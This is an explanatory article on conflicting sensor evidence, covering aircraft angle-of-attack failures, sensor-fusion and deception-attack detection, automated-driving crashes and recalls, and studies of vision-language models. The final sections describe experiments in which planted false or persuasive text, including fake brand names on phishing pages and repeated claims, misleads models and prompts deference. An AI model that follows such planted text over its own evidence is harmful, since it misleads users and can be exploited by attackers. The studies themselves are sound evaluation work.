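On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 operating as XL Airways Germany flight 888T crashed into the sea off the south of France, killing all seven people on board. The aircraft had three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls. BEA's *Information Sheet I*, a summary from the French air accident investigation bureau, states that sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight and did not move again.

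Albright (2016) reproduces extracts from BEA's full report, which traced the fault to a rinse three days earlier. Workers had washed dust off the aircraft without covering the sensors, and water got into two of them and froze in flight. Both sensors stuck within about two minutes, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, both plausible angles for cruising. The monitoring system gave the crew no warning.

The crew then tested the automatic stall protections by deliberately slowing down at about 3,000 feet, instead of the 14,000 feet in Airbus's manual. The frozen sensors kept reporting cruise angles, so the protections never engaged. Sensor 3 was working and set off the stall warning at 99 knots. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the captain applied full thrust, but the automatic trim had already moved the horizontal stabiliser fully nose-up and nobody moved it back. The recording ended 62 seconds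 after the first warning. The causes therefore included the improvised test and the crew's lack of training for it, as well as the frozen sensors.

BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), from the German accident investigation bureau, explains how two faulty sensors can lead flight control computers to reject a correct one. In 2014, sensors 1 and 2 on an Airbus A321 froze while it was climbing over Spain, and the computers eventually rejected sensor 3, which was correct. The computers compare each sensor with the average of all three and reject any that deviates by more than a set amount. If two sensors are stuck at the same value, the third is always twice as far from the average as they are, so it is rejected first. The computers also use only sensors 1 and 2 in their calculations as long as both remain accepted.

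The consequences in 2014 were the reverse of those in 2008. The protections engage at a lower angle as the aircraft goes faster, and on the A321 that angle fell below the frozen value. The protections therefore pushed the nose down when there was no danger of a stall, and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute before the crew levelled off. A rule of stopping on any alarm would have been right for flight 888T, where only sensor 3 detected the danger, but it wouldn't have helped the A321, where two sensors raised a false alarm together.

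One comparison did expose the fault on flight 888T. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. When the two figures diverged, a cockpit display showed a message to check the weight, but the crew didn't notice it. The comparison worked because water in the angle-of-attack sensors couldn't affect the fuel-based figure, an independence that three copies of the same sensor don't offer.

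### Intervals and deceived sensors

Voting can work for distances as well as alarms if each sensor reports an interval. Suppose a working sensor's interval always contains the true distance and at most f of n sensors are faulty. Then at least n − f intervals contain the true distance, so it must lie where at least n − f intervals overlap.

The robot's range sensor gives a clearance of 0.4 to 1.2 m and its camera gives 2.2 to 3.8 m, with two standard deviations on each side. These intervals don't overlap, so at least one sensor is wrong, but we can't tell which from these two intervals alone. Suppose the robot also has a radar that gives 0.6 to 1.4 m and an ultrasonic sensor that gives 0.5 to 1.1 m. If at most one of the four sensors is faulty, the true clearance is between 0.6 and 1.1 m, the only place where three of the intervals overlap.

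Keith Marzullo's method takes the midpoint of the range where enough intervals overlap, which is 0.85 m here. Richard Brooks and Sitharama Iyengar's method averages the midpoints of all the stretches where enough intervals overlap, giving more weight to those where more intervals overlap. It also gives 0.85 m in this example. For a stopping decision, the near end of the range, 0.6 m, is more relevant than either method's result.

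In *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks*, Temprana Alonso, Shirani and Iyengar (2022) simulated ten sensors, with one to seven of them faulty. Both methods they tested performed well as long as no more than a third of the sensors were faulty, the same range in which earlier work had proved worst-case guarantees. On flight 888T, two thirds of the sensors were faulty. Some methods tolerate more faults, such as the one in *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021), which requires only that an attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors.

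The faulty sensors in that simulation gave readings unrelated to the truth, whereas an attacker would choose false readings that look plausible. In the two-sensor example, a camera reading passes the gate if it is no more than 0.87 m longer than the range sensor's. An attacker who kept the camera reading at that limit could make the fused clearance about 0.17 m too long at every step.

Tian, Li and Zhong (2026), in *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, try to expose stealthy attacks on a vehicle's sensors by adding small, bounded changes to its control inputs. Their method calculates which sensor outputs are possible if the suspect sensors are uncompromised, and which are possible under each suspected attack. It then chooses the control changes that push these sets apart. Once the sets no longer overlap, the readings show which sensors are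 compromised, even if there are several. The researchers tested the method on a simulated drone with false satellite positioning and lidar data. The method needs some sensors that the attacker can't reach, because it uses them to calculate what uncompromised readings would look like.

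## What automated driving failures show

To stay inside a safety limit, an automated car has to detect a hazard, identify it, predict how it will move, choose a response and keep to it. Crash and recall records often show which of these steps failed, but they rarely show whether two sensors disagreed. Some failures that look like sensor conflicts have other causes.

Who wrote the record also matters. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents independently, although it depends on companies for much of the data. In a recall, the manufacturer describes its own defect on a form published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Such a recall covers all the vehicles that ran the faulty software, which can be thousands of times the number that malfunctioned.

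### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a lidar, eight radars and ten cameras. The system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 110 m away. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the labels that the software then gave her, and the sensor behind each one:

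| Seconds before impact | Sensor and label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar: vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Lidar: other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Lidar: vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Lidar: vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar: switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and left lane |
| 2.6 | Lidar: bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Lidar: bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
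| 1.5 | Lidar: unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

Every time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It treated the object as stationary until it had built up a new history of positions. It then predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. Objects labelled "other" had no assumed goal, and the software ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. Herzberg's successive positions would have shown that she was walking steadily across the road, but until the last moments the software did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

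The closest thing to a sensor conflict came at the start. The radar had estimated her speed, and 0.4 seconds later the software predicted a stationary object based on the lidar, which had only just detected her and had not yet measured her speed. Every later label in the table came from the lidar, so this was mainly a case of the software changing its interpretation of one sensor's data. A consistency gate that compared the sensors' distances would probably have found nothing wrong, because the system's estimate of her position was roughly right throughout. An alarm for repeated label changes might have caught the problem.

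The car's response made things worse. *Blind Spot*, a summary of the crash, reports that 1.5 seconds before impact the software planned to swerve around her as if she were standing still, then dropped the plan when the lidar identified a moving bicycle. The NTSB found that by 1.2 seconds before impact the system had determined that a collision was imminent, and that the system's braking could not prevent it.

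Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back its planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the human operator took over. Uber told investigators it added this delay because false alarms could otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. If the hazard remained after one second, the car would brake up to its limits only when that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound a warning and slow gradually. The Volvo's own emergency braking was off during the test, and the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

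A car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 m to stop within Uber's braking limits, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at constant speed. The car could therefore still have stopped without emergency braking when the lidar first labelled Herzberg a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer stop in time within the limits, but braking within them from then on would have reduced its speed by about 8 mph. The one-second delay amounts to a judgement about how bad needless stops are, and it prevented even this reduction in speed.

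Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later told the NTSB its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. If so, the sensors had provided enough information and the fault lay in how the software used it. This is weaker evidence than a test on new cases, because Uber's engineers already knew what the revised software had to detect.

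### A collision that the software misread

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to review the incident, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore pulled out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. Exponent also found that the woman's feet and lower legs remained visible to a camera on the left side of the car. The system briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

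This case is closer to a true conflict than the Tempe crash, because the camera image contained evidence against the software's conclusion about what had happened. But the software never drew a competing conclusion from that evidence, so it had nothing to reconcile. In Tang and colleagues' terms, the input contained an objective conflict that never became an effective one inside the system. A better rule for choosing between sensors could have helped only if the software had first recognised the legs. A simpler safeguard would have been for the car to stay still after hitting a person until it had located them.

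### Detecting a hazard and driving on

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit came to flood water that it couldn't safely cross. The car detected that the water might be impassable, but drove on at reduced speed. The recall covers 3,791 driving systems.

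In this case the car detected the water, and Waymo doesn't mention any disagreement between sensors about whether the road was flooded. The word "potentially" suggests that the software was unsure whether the car could get through. That would be understandable, because a camera or lidar can detect the surface of water much more easily than its depth. Slowing down makes sense if the car uses the extra time to find out whether the road is passable, and stops if it can't tell. Otherwise it is a poor compromise, because the car would still drive into water it can't get through, and would slow down needlessly if the road were passable.

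Waymo's interim remedy uses weather-related restrictions and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when flooding is likely. It reduces how often a car encounters a flood, but the filing doesn't describe any change in how a car responds to one. In its acknowledgement, NHTSA reminded Waymo that the company still had to describe a final remedy.

Automated cars sometimes stop correctly but then move off too soon. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, describes cars that stopped or were stopping for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then moved off before the bus had turned off its lights or retracted the arm. Waymo's description of the defect also mentions features that keep its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, so a competing rule may have overridden the stop. The fix may not have worked. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving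 Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 and that most of the school bus violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

Another recall that month followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Waymo says its car followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Losing sight of the officer doesn't create conflicting evidence, because no sensor has detected a signal to go. A human driver would normally keep waiting if a lorry hid the officer for a moment. To do the same, an automated car has to keep the order in memory after the officer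 disappears from the camera image. Waymo completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

### Limits missed or outranked

In its 2025 recall over gates and chains, Waymo lists seven collisions with such barriers that NHTSA had asked about and nine more with similar barriers (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025). All happened between December 2022 and December 2024, and none caused injuries. Waymo attributes them to how the system detected the barrier or how it responded, but doesn't say which explanation applies to which collision. A chain could cause a sensor conflict because it is thin enough for most laser pulses to pass above or below it, even when it is clear in a camera image. The filing includes no sensor readings, so this remains a guess.

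The recall over freeway construction zones is more informative. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes 13 cases in which its cars entered these zones. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars on 18 May drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the Bay Area cars did this because the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

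The Phoenix construction zones were planned in advance, so a map could in principle have included them. If the map showed an open ramp and the camera software had read the closure sign, the camera evidence would have conflicted with the map. But the software didn't recognise the signs, so the car had no sensor evidence to compare with the map. Waymo's later remedy includes changes that better identify planned construction zones.

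Giving another hazard priority is a different problem. Suppose a car correctly detects a closed lane on one side and a fast-approaching vehicle on the other. Even with more accurate sensors, it would still have to choose between two safety limits, so the software needs a rule that ranks the dangers. Waymo's remedy addresses both explanations by improving recognition of construction zones and giving higher priority to avoiding them. It also slows the car when the software detects that it may be in one, which gives some protection even if the first two changes fail.

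Waymo started installing the new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June, but the problem returned in the autumn. Rivers reports that the filing for a new recall, 26E086, lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the filing's description of the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to such lanes, but the three cars on 9 November still entered lanes that cones marked as closed.

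Reports differ on when those last three entries happened. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives 5 November, which would put them before the update. The 9 November date puts them after it and also fits KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a 17 November article that places the entries in the previous week.

The vehicle counts differ as well, partly because reports mix up the recalls:

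| Recall | Filed | Systems covered | Events described |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25E-034, gates and chains | May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 collisions |
| 26E026, flooded lanes | May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 entry into flood water |
| 26E035, construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 entries |
| 26E086, closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 incidents |

NHTSA's acknowledgement letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), also gives the June figure of 3,871 vehicles. For November, Rivers gives 4,488, but The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gives 3,871. That report may have repeated the June figure. The flood recall's 3,791 is also easy to confuse with 3,871.

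California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones despite earlier restrictions and fixes. The department also cited an incident on Highway 280 in San Francisco. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a video of a Waymo car trying to pass highway patrol officers who were conducting a traffic break, a manoeuvre that slows all the traffic behind them. The ban will stay in place until Waymo shows that its corrections work. After the ban, Waymo suspended freeway driving in its other markets too, and in late November it was still working on a final remedy for the closed-lane defect.

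Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. According to Rivers, the company also says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A list of incidents can't confirm or refute that figure, because it leaves out the miles the cars drove without trouble. The incidents show that a software update can fail to fix a defect even when the company knows what the limit looks like and has several examples to work from.

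### When cameras degrade without a warning

Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), uses only cameras and requires driver supervision. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of FSD crashes in poor visibility to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closes the preliminary phase, counts nine crashes, one fatal. It estimates that 2,410,002 vehicles are affected, while reports of the upgraded investigation put the number at about 3.2 million.

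The alleged defect is in the software that should detect when the cameras have degraded. NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA learned of more crashes in similar conditions from Tesla's responses, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

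FSD relied only on cameras in these cars, so different kinds of sensor could not conflict. The cameras can contradict each other, but fog or low sun may affect several of them at once, which is a common-cause failure. Without another kind of sensor to compare against, the degradation detector has to recognise poor images from the images themselves. If it fails, the system keeps relying on the cameras as if they were as precise as usual, like the robot whose camera had a wrongly stated error. The driver is a second source of information, but an inattentive driver may need a warning, and the glare that degrades a camera can also dazzle a person.

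Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened in November 2023. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. In March NHTSA still did not know when the update had gone out or which cars had it. NHTSA also believes gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting of crashes during part of the period. Tesla has also announced a technique called direct photon counting, which it says eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Even if it does, it wouldn't recover light that fog or dust has blocked.

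NHTSA followed up in July with a long list of questions for Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. One concerns a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA wants to know why Tesla made the change and whether it tested the effect on drivers. The change matters to the investigation because a correct detection doesn't help much if the driver doesn't notice the alert.

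### The dispute over adding sensors

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in August 2025 that lidar and radar make cars less safe because of what he called sensor contention, in which radar and cameras disagree and it is unclear which should prevail. He said that Tesla had turned off the radars in its cars to improve safety. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, had made a more detailed case in a 2021 talk. He said that the radar repeatedly lost and regained the car ahead when that car braked hard. It also had trouble distinguishing a bridge over the road from a stopped vehicle, which could make the Tesla brake for no reason.

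Needless braking is dangerous because a following driver may not stop in time. It can also lead engineers to weaken a system's response to real hazards, as the delay in Uber's software shows. The Tempe documents don't attribute Uber's false alarms to disagreements between sensors, so they support Tesla's concern about false alarms more than its explanation of them.

Supporters of multiple sensors reply that disagreement is useful because it exposes errors. On flight 888T, comparison with an independent source did this. If a camera misses a vehicle in fog and the car has no other sensor, the error remains, but the software has no independent evidence of it. In the nuScenes count by Cao and colleagues, the lidar and camera detectors each found objects that the other missed, but the count omits false alarms, which are central to Tesla's argument.

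The mathematics of sensor fusion partly supports both sides. Musk's question has standard answers, such as weighting the sensors by reliability or stopping when they differ too much. But the weights are correct only if the software knows how precise each sensor is at that moment. When a radar intermittently reports bridges as obstacles, the software can misjudge its precision, and a badly designed system might then do better without it. The radars that Tesla removed are also a poor guide to how well lidar or newer, higher-resolution radars would work.

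Crash records alone can't show whether cars are safer with several types of sensor than with only cameras. Uber's car had radar, lidar and cameras and still killed a pedestrian. Waymo's cars also carry all three, and they drove past cones. Tesla's cars crashed using only cameras. But a driver supervises Tesla's FSD, while a Waymo car has no driver, and the two systems also differ in their maps, roads and software. Any of these differences could explain a gap in their crash rates.

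For a fair comparison, engineers could record drives with cameras, radar and lidar, then run camera-only and multi-sensor software, developed with equal effort, on the same recordings. They would need to count missed obstacles and false alarms separately for clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. Tesla's argument would hold only in conditions where the extra sensors, even with well-designed fusion, caused more harm through needless braking than they prevented by detecting obstacles that cameras missed. Recordings can't show how other drivers would react to a sudden stop, so the engineers would also need results from the road, with the distance driven in each condition.

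In a July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for some of this evidence, including detection distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and any tests in poor visibility from before or after Tesla's 2021 move to cameras alone. It also asked for counts of correct and false detections by the software that monitors visibility, and for details of any changes Tesla made to reduce needless braking. NHTSA also asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limitations of a camera-only system. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but without the tests behind the document we can't tell how large that benefit was or how many false alarms came with it.

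Even with complete answers, the mileage figures alone wouldn't give a crash rate per mile in fog, because the letter asks for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model but not by weather. A comparison of Tesla's cars before and after the change would test only the radars and fusion software that Tesla used at the time, so it would be strong evidence about whether Tesla was right to remove those radars but weaker evidence about whether cars in general need more than cameras.

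### What the filings leave out

Waymo's recall filings on gates, flooded lanes and construction zones give no cause in the field meant for one. Their defect descriptions offer some explanation but don't identify the sensors involved. They record that a car slowed before a flood or drove between cones, but not what its lidar and cameras each detected.

The NTSB's Tempe timeline is much better because it names the sensor behind each label. But after the first radar detection, it lists only the lidar's labels. The software combined radar, lidar and camera data and prioritised some tracking methods over others. The camera software could therefore have recognised a pedestrian and its classification could have been discarded, but the timeline doesn't show whether this happened.

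To establish whether a conflict occurred, investigators would need each sensor's output over time, how much error the software assigned to it, and the rule that produced the final decision. The car would have to record these before combining the sensor outputs, because the combined estimate may no longer show the disagreement. Without that record, "failing to recognize the construction zone" could mean that every sensor missed the cones, or that one detected them and the software rejected its reading.

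## Which channel vision-language models follow

Crash records rarely show what each sensor detected, but in a laboratory researchers choose every input. In the standard experiment on vision-language models (VLMs), they give the model an image and a text that support different answers to a question, then count how often its answer matches each source. The closest case for a robot is a message that the aisle is clear while the camera image shows an obstacle. Except for a few that pair pictures with the wrong sound, these experiments don't test conflicts between physical sensors.

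*Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a model sees a photograph of birds and must choose whether the highest one is in flight, sitting, nesting or resting. The bird is flying, but the accompanying text describes it as perched on a wooden surface, citing its still posture and the lack of motion blur. A model that answers "flight" has followed the image and one that answers "sitting" has followed the text, while the other two options match neither.

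If a model couldn't recognise a flying bird, an answer of "sitting" wouldn't show that false text had misled it. Zhang, Ding and colleagues therefore started with 2,000 questions and kept the 920 that all 11 of their models answered correctly without any false text. Other researchers also test the text alone to check that it leads the model to the wrong answer.

### How much false text lowers accuracy

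In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) concluded that VLMs have "blind faith in text". They tested ten models on four tasks: answering questions about everyday photographs, answering questions about documents, solving maths problems with figures, and identifying the brand behind a web page. In the brand task, the false text was a misleading brand name in the page's code. For the other tasks, GPT-4o wrote a true and a false description for each image. The prompt included a warning that the text might contain errors.

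The researchers ran each question with the image alone, the text alone and both together. They then took the questions on which the two sources led a model to different answers, and calculated a text preference ratio, which is the number of text answers divided by the number of text and image answers combined. If 100 such questions produce 60 text answers, 20 image answers and 20 that match neither, the ratio is 60/80, or 75%. These are the results for everyday photographs:

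| Model | Accuracy, image alone | Accuracy with false text | Text preference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 67% | 68% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 71% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70% | 52% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86% | 51% | 29% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76% | 49% | 59% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83% | 43% | 68% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 81% | 38% | 74% |
| Phi-3.5 | 76% | 35% | 74% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79% | 29% | 86% |
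| Claude Haiku | 50% | 26% | 83% |

"Blind faith" fairly describes the models at the bottom of the table, but not Claude Sonnet or GPT-4o. The ratio can also be misleading because it leaves out answers that match neither source. Qwen2-VL-7B has almost the same ratio as GPT-4o, but its accuracy fell by 35 percentage points, compared with 8 for GPT-4o, so the false text probably led it to give many answers that matched neither source.

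The loss of accuracy also depended on the task. On maths problems, even Claude Sonnet's accuracy fell from 56% to 49%, and GPT-4o's fell from 59% to 41%. On web pages, neither model lost any accuracy and Qwen2-VL-7B lost only 3 points, but Molmo-7B-D fell from 87% to 41%. Molmo-7B-D's drop is worrying because phishing sites plant false brand names in their code to avoid detection.

Deng and colleagues looked for factors that change the preference. Larger LLaVA-NeXT models followed false text less often, as the table shows. Text related to the question had more influence than unrelated text, and models tended to follow whichever source led to a more confident answer when used alone. Instructions had little effect. Qwen2-VL-7B's ratio averaged 14.2% with a prompt to focus on the image and 16.8% with a prompt to focus on the text.

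Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. Training LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 examples, some with true, false or irrelevant text, raised its accuracy with false text from 29% to 71%. Deng and colleagues suggest that the preference for text arises because developers build VLMs on language models that have learned from far more text than images. The fine-tuning result fits that explanation but also fits others, such as a lack of training examples in which the text is wrong.

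### Arguments and plain repetition

In the bird example, the text includes an argument for its answer. ConText-VQA, a dataset by Zhang, Ding and colleagues, has four kinds of false message for each question: a repeated claim, a seemingly logical argument, a claim of expertise, and an emotional appeal. After a single message, average accuracy across the 11 models tested fell from 100% to 52%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was used to generate the messages, did best at 85%, and GPT-4o mini did worst at 16%. The other models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and small open models from the Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-OneVision families.

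Models differed in which messages misled them. GPT-4o kept 80% accuracy against logical arguments but only 26% against repetition. Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed the opposite pattern, with 43% against arguments and 82% against repetition. An argument about folded wings offers a reason to reconsider the photograph, but repetition adds no evidence. When GPT-4o changes its answer after repetition, this therefore looks more like deference to the user than a judgement about the bird. Every message also states what the answer should be, so the experiment mixes a claim with something close to an instruction, as a worker does when telling a robot that the aisle is clear and to go ahead.

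Adding a system prompt with instructions to check the image carefully raised average accuracy by only 4 to 9 points in the four commercial models. The researchers had switched off the models' thinking mode, and leaving it on might have helped more than the prompt did.

### A preference that shifts with the task

*Mixed Signals* (Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka, 2025) found that models often switch from relying on text to relying on images as a problem gets harder. In one test, the text gives a polynomial as a formula and the image plots its curve, but the researchers changed one root so that the two have different solutions. The five models mostly gave the formula's answer for straight lines, but relied increasingly on the plot from the second degree up. This makes sense because a linear equation is easy to solve, while the roots of a cubic are hard to calculate but easy to see where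 the curve crosses the axis.

In another test, models had to judge whether two points in a network were connected, given a table of connections as text and a drawing as the image. When the network had at least 32 links, most models relied only on the drawing. Pezeshkpour and colleagues score each model's preference on each task by subtracting the percentage of answers that followed the text from the percentage that followed the image. The scores range from −74.4 to +56.8 across Qwen2-VL (7B and 72B), Llama 3.2 90B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o.

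The pattern has exceptions. The Qwen models showed no clear trend when they had to identify the shape of a function, and harder science questions mainly produced more wrong answers. The measures of difficulty, such as the number of characters in a formula, are also rough. But when the researchers asked the models which source would be easier to use, the stronger models usually named the one they went on to follow. A preference for the easier source may also explain part of Deng and colleagues' result. Their descriptions contain everything needed to answer the question, while the model has to interpret the photograph, so the text was probably easier to use.

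### The same words as text or as a picture

*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* removes most of that difference by using documents instead of photographs. Its images show written passages, so the same words can be presented as text or as an image. The researchers first asked 13 models each question five times without a passage, and kept it only if a model always gave the same answer. They then supplied a passage that contradicted that answer, and counted a model as following the passage only if it gave the passage's answer in all three attempts.

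If I is the rate at which a model follows pictures and T the rate at which it follows text, the preference is

G = 100 × (I − T) / (I + T)

Zero means no preference, and +60 means the model follows pictures four times as often as text. With one passage at a time, nine of the 13 models followed the picture more often on each of two datasets, although many differences were small. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest preference for pictures, at +43 and +23. GPT-4o scored +10 on one dataset and −15 on the other.

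Next, the researchers gave each model two passages, one as text and one as a picture, each with a different false answer. The model already knew the right answer, so following either passage was a mistake. The table shows G for six of the models. ConflictQA uses passages that a language model wrote separately for each answer, while NQ-Swap replaces only the answer in a real passage.

| Model | ConflictQA, picture first | ConflictQA, text first | NQ-Swap, picture first | NQ-Swap, text first |
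|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +79 | +85 | +4 | +19 |
| GPT-5.4 | +2 | +63 | +4 | +7 |
| GPT-4o | +4 | −19 | +7 | +5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −69 | +74 | +33 | +30 |
| InternVL3-8B | −93 | +59 | −47 | +22 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −82 | −86 | −31 | −43 |

On ConflictQA, InternVL3-8B followed the text about 28 times as often as the picture when the picture came first, but followed the picture nearly four times as often as the text when the text came first. Switching the order changed which source the model favoured for eight of the 13 models on ConflictQA and six on NQ-Swap. In 12 of these 14 cases, the model favoured the later source. Some models have a stable preference, such as LLaVA-v1.6-34B for text, but it doesn't carry over to other models. The experiment also provides little evidence about object recognition, because all its images are pictures of writing.

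### Separating the source from its position

If a model favours whatever comes last, an experiment that always puts the text last will exaggerate its preference for text. *Same Evidence, Different Judgments* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in three vision models and three speech models, using 240 photographs from each of two collections and 240 recordings from each of two others. Every prompt told the model to answer from the image or recording, then gave that source and a conflicting description, and finally asked a question with two options. The two versions of each prompt differed only in whether the source or the description came first.

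Given only the image or recording, the models chose the right answer 88 to 99% of the time. When the text conflicted with the image or recording, the models followed the image or recording more often if it came last rather than first. The increase was 10 to 28 percentage points across all 12 combinations of model and collection. In one collection, Idefics3-8B followed it 95% of the time when it came last, up from 67%. When the text was unrelated to the question, the order changed accuracy by at most 6 points, so most of the effect depends on the conflict.

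Order doesn't explain all of the reliance on text. Even with the recording last, the speech models followed it in only 29 to 54% of conflicts, although the prompt told them to answer from it. In the vision tests, explicitly telling the models to give the image priority in a conflict left the order effect at 89 to 145% of its original size.

Deng and colleagues had found the opposite effect of order in Phi-3.5, which followed the text more when the image came last. Li, Wang and colleagues reproduced that result with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and found a likely cause. In the earlier design, the task instructions and the warning about errors had moved with the text. On the same 807 questions, putting the image last lowered the share of answers that followed the image by 29 percentage points if the instructions moved too, but raised it by 10 points if they stayed at the start.

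In some of these models, moving a camera image from before a worker's message to after it would often change the answer. An agent's developers may never think of this order as a safety decision, and the software might set it by arrival time alone.

### When sound contradicts the picture

*Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (Chen, Chakka and colleagues, 2025) tested a conflict between two physical channels, image and sound. Its benchmark, MMA-Bench, contains 658 short videos in which a visible object makes the sound, and a copy of each with the soundtrack of a different event. One copy shows a church bell with the sound of a dog barking. The researchers ask separately what the video shows and what the sound is, so a model can answer both questions correctly by treating the channels separately.

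When videos had the wrong soundtrack, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and VideoLLaMA2 lost roughly 15 to 25% of their accuracy on questions about the picture and on questions about the sound. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and PandaGPT stayed as accurate on the picture but fell to between 1 and 4% on the sound, probably because they named the visible object instead. When the researchers replaced the original soundtracks with silence, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite still answered 59% of the sound questions correctly, which it could only have done from the picture. Good results on ordinary videos are therefore weak evidence that a model uses sound. A robot controlled by a model that ignores sound could fail to respond to a forklift that it can hear but can't see.

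False captions also lowered accuracy in all four models, and they hurt Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and PandaGPT more than the wrong soundtrack did. Text had the most influence on these two models. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) found a similar preference for words over tone of voice and other vocal cues. Across six audio models, answers followed the text in an average of 78% of mismatched items.

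The preference for pictures over sound is sometimes weaker. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) reports that when a picture and a recording conflicted, answers followed the picture 57% of the time and the recording 43%, before the researchers trained the model on conflicting examples.

### Results for newer models

Most of the models described so far are small or date from 2024 and 2025. The most recent ones tested are GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash. *Which Source Wins?* (Ghosh, Gupta and Wang, 2026) gave them 229 charts paired with written reports that supported different answers from the charts. Both models mostly followed the chart. Among answers that clearly matched one source, only 3.5% of GPT-5.6-Luna's and 14.4% of Gemini-3.5-Flash's followed the report, even when the researchers blurred the chart slightly.

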